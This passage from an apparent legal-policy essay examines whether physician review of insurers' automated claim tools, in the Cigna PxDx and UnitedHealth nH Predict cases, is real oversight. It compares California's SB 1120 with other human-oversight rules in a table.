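A physician who works for a health insurer usually doesn't meet the patient, and the insurer saves money when the physician refuses a claim. In *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*, Bar-Ilan University law researchers ask whether a reviewing physician supervises the AI or is "merely lending institutional legitimacy to an automated process". Two American lawsuits raise that question.

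In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments it would cover for that diagnosis. When they did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 2,500 hours at the clinic physician's 30 seconds per draft.

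Cigna disputed the report. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still receive a bill, however.

Patients sued in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

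Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not review individual patients' records. It is weaker evidence that the refusals were wrong. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, reading the patient's file might not change the decision. But a mismatch between two codes can also mean that a doctor's office entered the wrong diagnosis or that the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test, and a reviewer would have to open the file to find out.

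The case against UnitedHealth concerns patients who need nursing care or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long they will need that care. The lawsuit, which families brought in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying on the predicted date even when patients' own doctors disagreed. It also alleges that the company disciplined employees who strayed from the predictions. If that is true, those employees had formal authority to depart from the predictions but risked discipline for using it. UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to guide families and care providers about what patients might need.

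In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They rely on documents in which UnitedHealth stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence.

The complaint puts the tool's error rate at 90%, because about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. It also states that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if the insurer refused 100,000 claims, patients would appeal about 200 and the insurer would reverse about 180. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal. Still, the figures suggest that many people with good cases never appealed, which makes the first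 review more important.

### What SB 1120 requires

California responded to such reports with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on January 1, 2025. Under the act, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

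The act also regulates the software. An insurer's tool may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and results, and state regulators may inspect it. The act covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not AI would not exempt such a system.

The act rules out the untrained claims assistant from the earlier example, who approves an insurer's refusals 40 at a time. A physician given the same list would be qualified, but approving all 40 refusals unread would still break the rule about considering each patient's circumstances, and *Swayze* contains no such rule.

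SB 1120 sets deadlines for a decision but no minimum time for making one. It also leaves out many patients, because federal law prevents states from regulating most self-funded employer plans and most aspects of private Medicare plans, including the plans in the UnitedHealth case. Similar federal rules have applied to private Medicare plans since 2024. They require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a professional with relevant expertise review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity.

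### The tests compared

The table compares the courts' conditions for a learned intermediary with the newer rules. "Proof of performance" means evidence that the reviewer catches errors without introducing too many new ones.

| | Learned intermediary cases | GDPR and guidelines | AI Act | UK draft guidance | California privacy rules | FDA guidance | SB 1120 | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
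| Expertise | Yes | Competence | Competence and training | Training and qualifications | Able to interpret the output | Health professional | Licence and competence in the clinical issue | Both |
| Information | Maker's warning and knowledge of the patient | All relevant data | System's capacities and limits | Relevant data and system's limits | Output and other relevant information | Basis of the recommendation | Patient's history and provider's recommendation | Both |
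| Individual attention | Yes, but presumed of physicians | Real influence on the decision | Possible, not required for most outputs | Every decision | Analysis of the output | Possible, not required | Every patient | Both |
| Time | No | No | No | No minimum | No | Excludes urgent decisions | No minimum | Newer rules only |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Both |
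| Proof of performance | No | No | No | No | No | No | Only for the software | Neither |

Judges in the vaccine cases set nearly the same conditions for individual judgment as regulators of credit scoring, despite the different purposes of their rules. The main difference is how an organisation shows that it meets those conditions. Most courts presume that a physician pays attention to the patient, whereas the British guidance and SB 1120 require attention in every case. In *Swayze*, the Fifth Circuit accepted Dr Attix as an intermediary although he never considered the dose of fentanyl. Under the ICO's criteria, his involvement in that decision would not have been meaningful.

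Almost none of these tests address how much time a reviewer has. Wisdom observed that the vaccine clinics often lacked time for individual judgments, and O'Hern that physicians had less time than before, but neither required a minimum. Even the FDA excludes only urgent decisions and does not address a physician who must make 120 routine ones in an hour. A fixed minimum would be a crude rule, since 30 seconds may be plenty for one renewal and far too little for another. A regulator could still require organisations to explain how a reviewer can do everything on its list in the time available.

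### Procedure and results

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the reviewer improves the decisions. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues would probably have met California's three conditions, since they had to inspect the system's sources and could keep their own answers. Yet their review added more errors than it corrected. An organisation with such reviewers could comply fully, avoid the rules' other duties and still make worse decisions than the AI alone.

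Strict procedure may also waste time. With the version of the renewals software that has a 1% error rate, the physician in the earlier example introduces about two and a half errors for every one corrected. Requiring this physician to review every draft carefully would take many hours and increase the number of errors.

A defender of these rules can reply that regulators can audit procedure before anybody gets hurt, whereas a failure-to-warn claim begins only after a patient has been injured. The ICO examined 30 employers without waiting for a rejected applicant to sue. An inspector with an insurer's logs could find 1.2-second reviews in an afternoon.

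Results are much harder to audit, because somebody has to establish the right answer for many decisions. When an insurer refuses a treatment, nobody may ever learn whether it would have worked. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off for the AI Act between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real reviewers, which are expensive and have to cover many settings.

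The reply is more convincing as a case that these rules can expose nominal reviews than as a case that they can identify real checks. An auditor can conclude that a review is nominal, without counting errors, if the reviewer lacks the relevant test result, has no authority to refuse or spends only a second on each case. But a reviewer can do everything on the ICO's list and still accept a plausible mistake.

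Legislators could require more where the stakes justify the cost. The AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate their systems are. A similar rule could require large deployers to report, for a sample of cases, how often the decision was wrong before and after human review. An insurer that denies 300,000 claims in two months could afford to have independent physicians re-examine a thousand of them.
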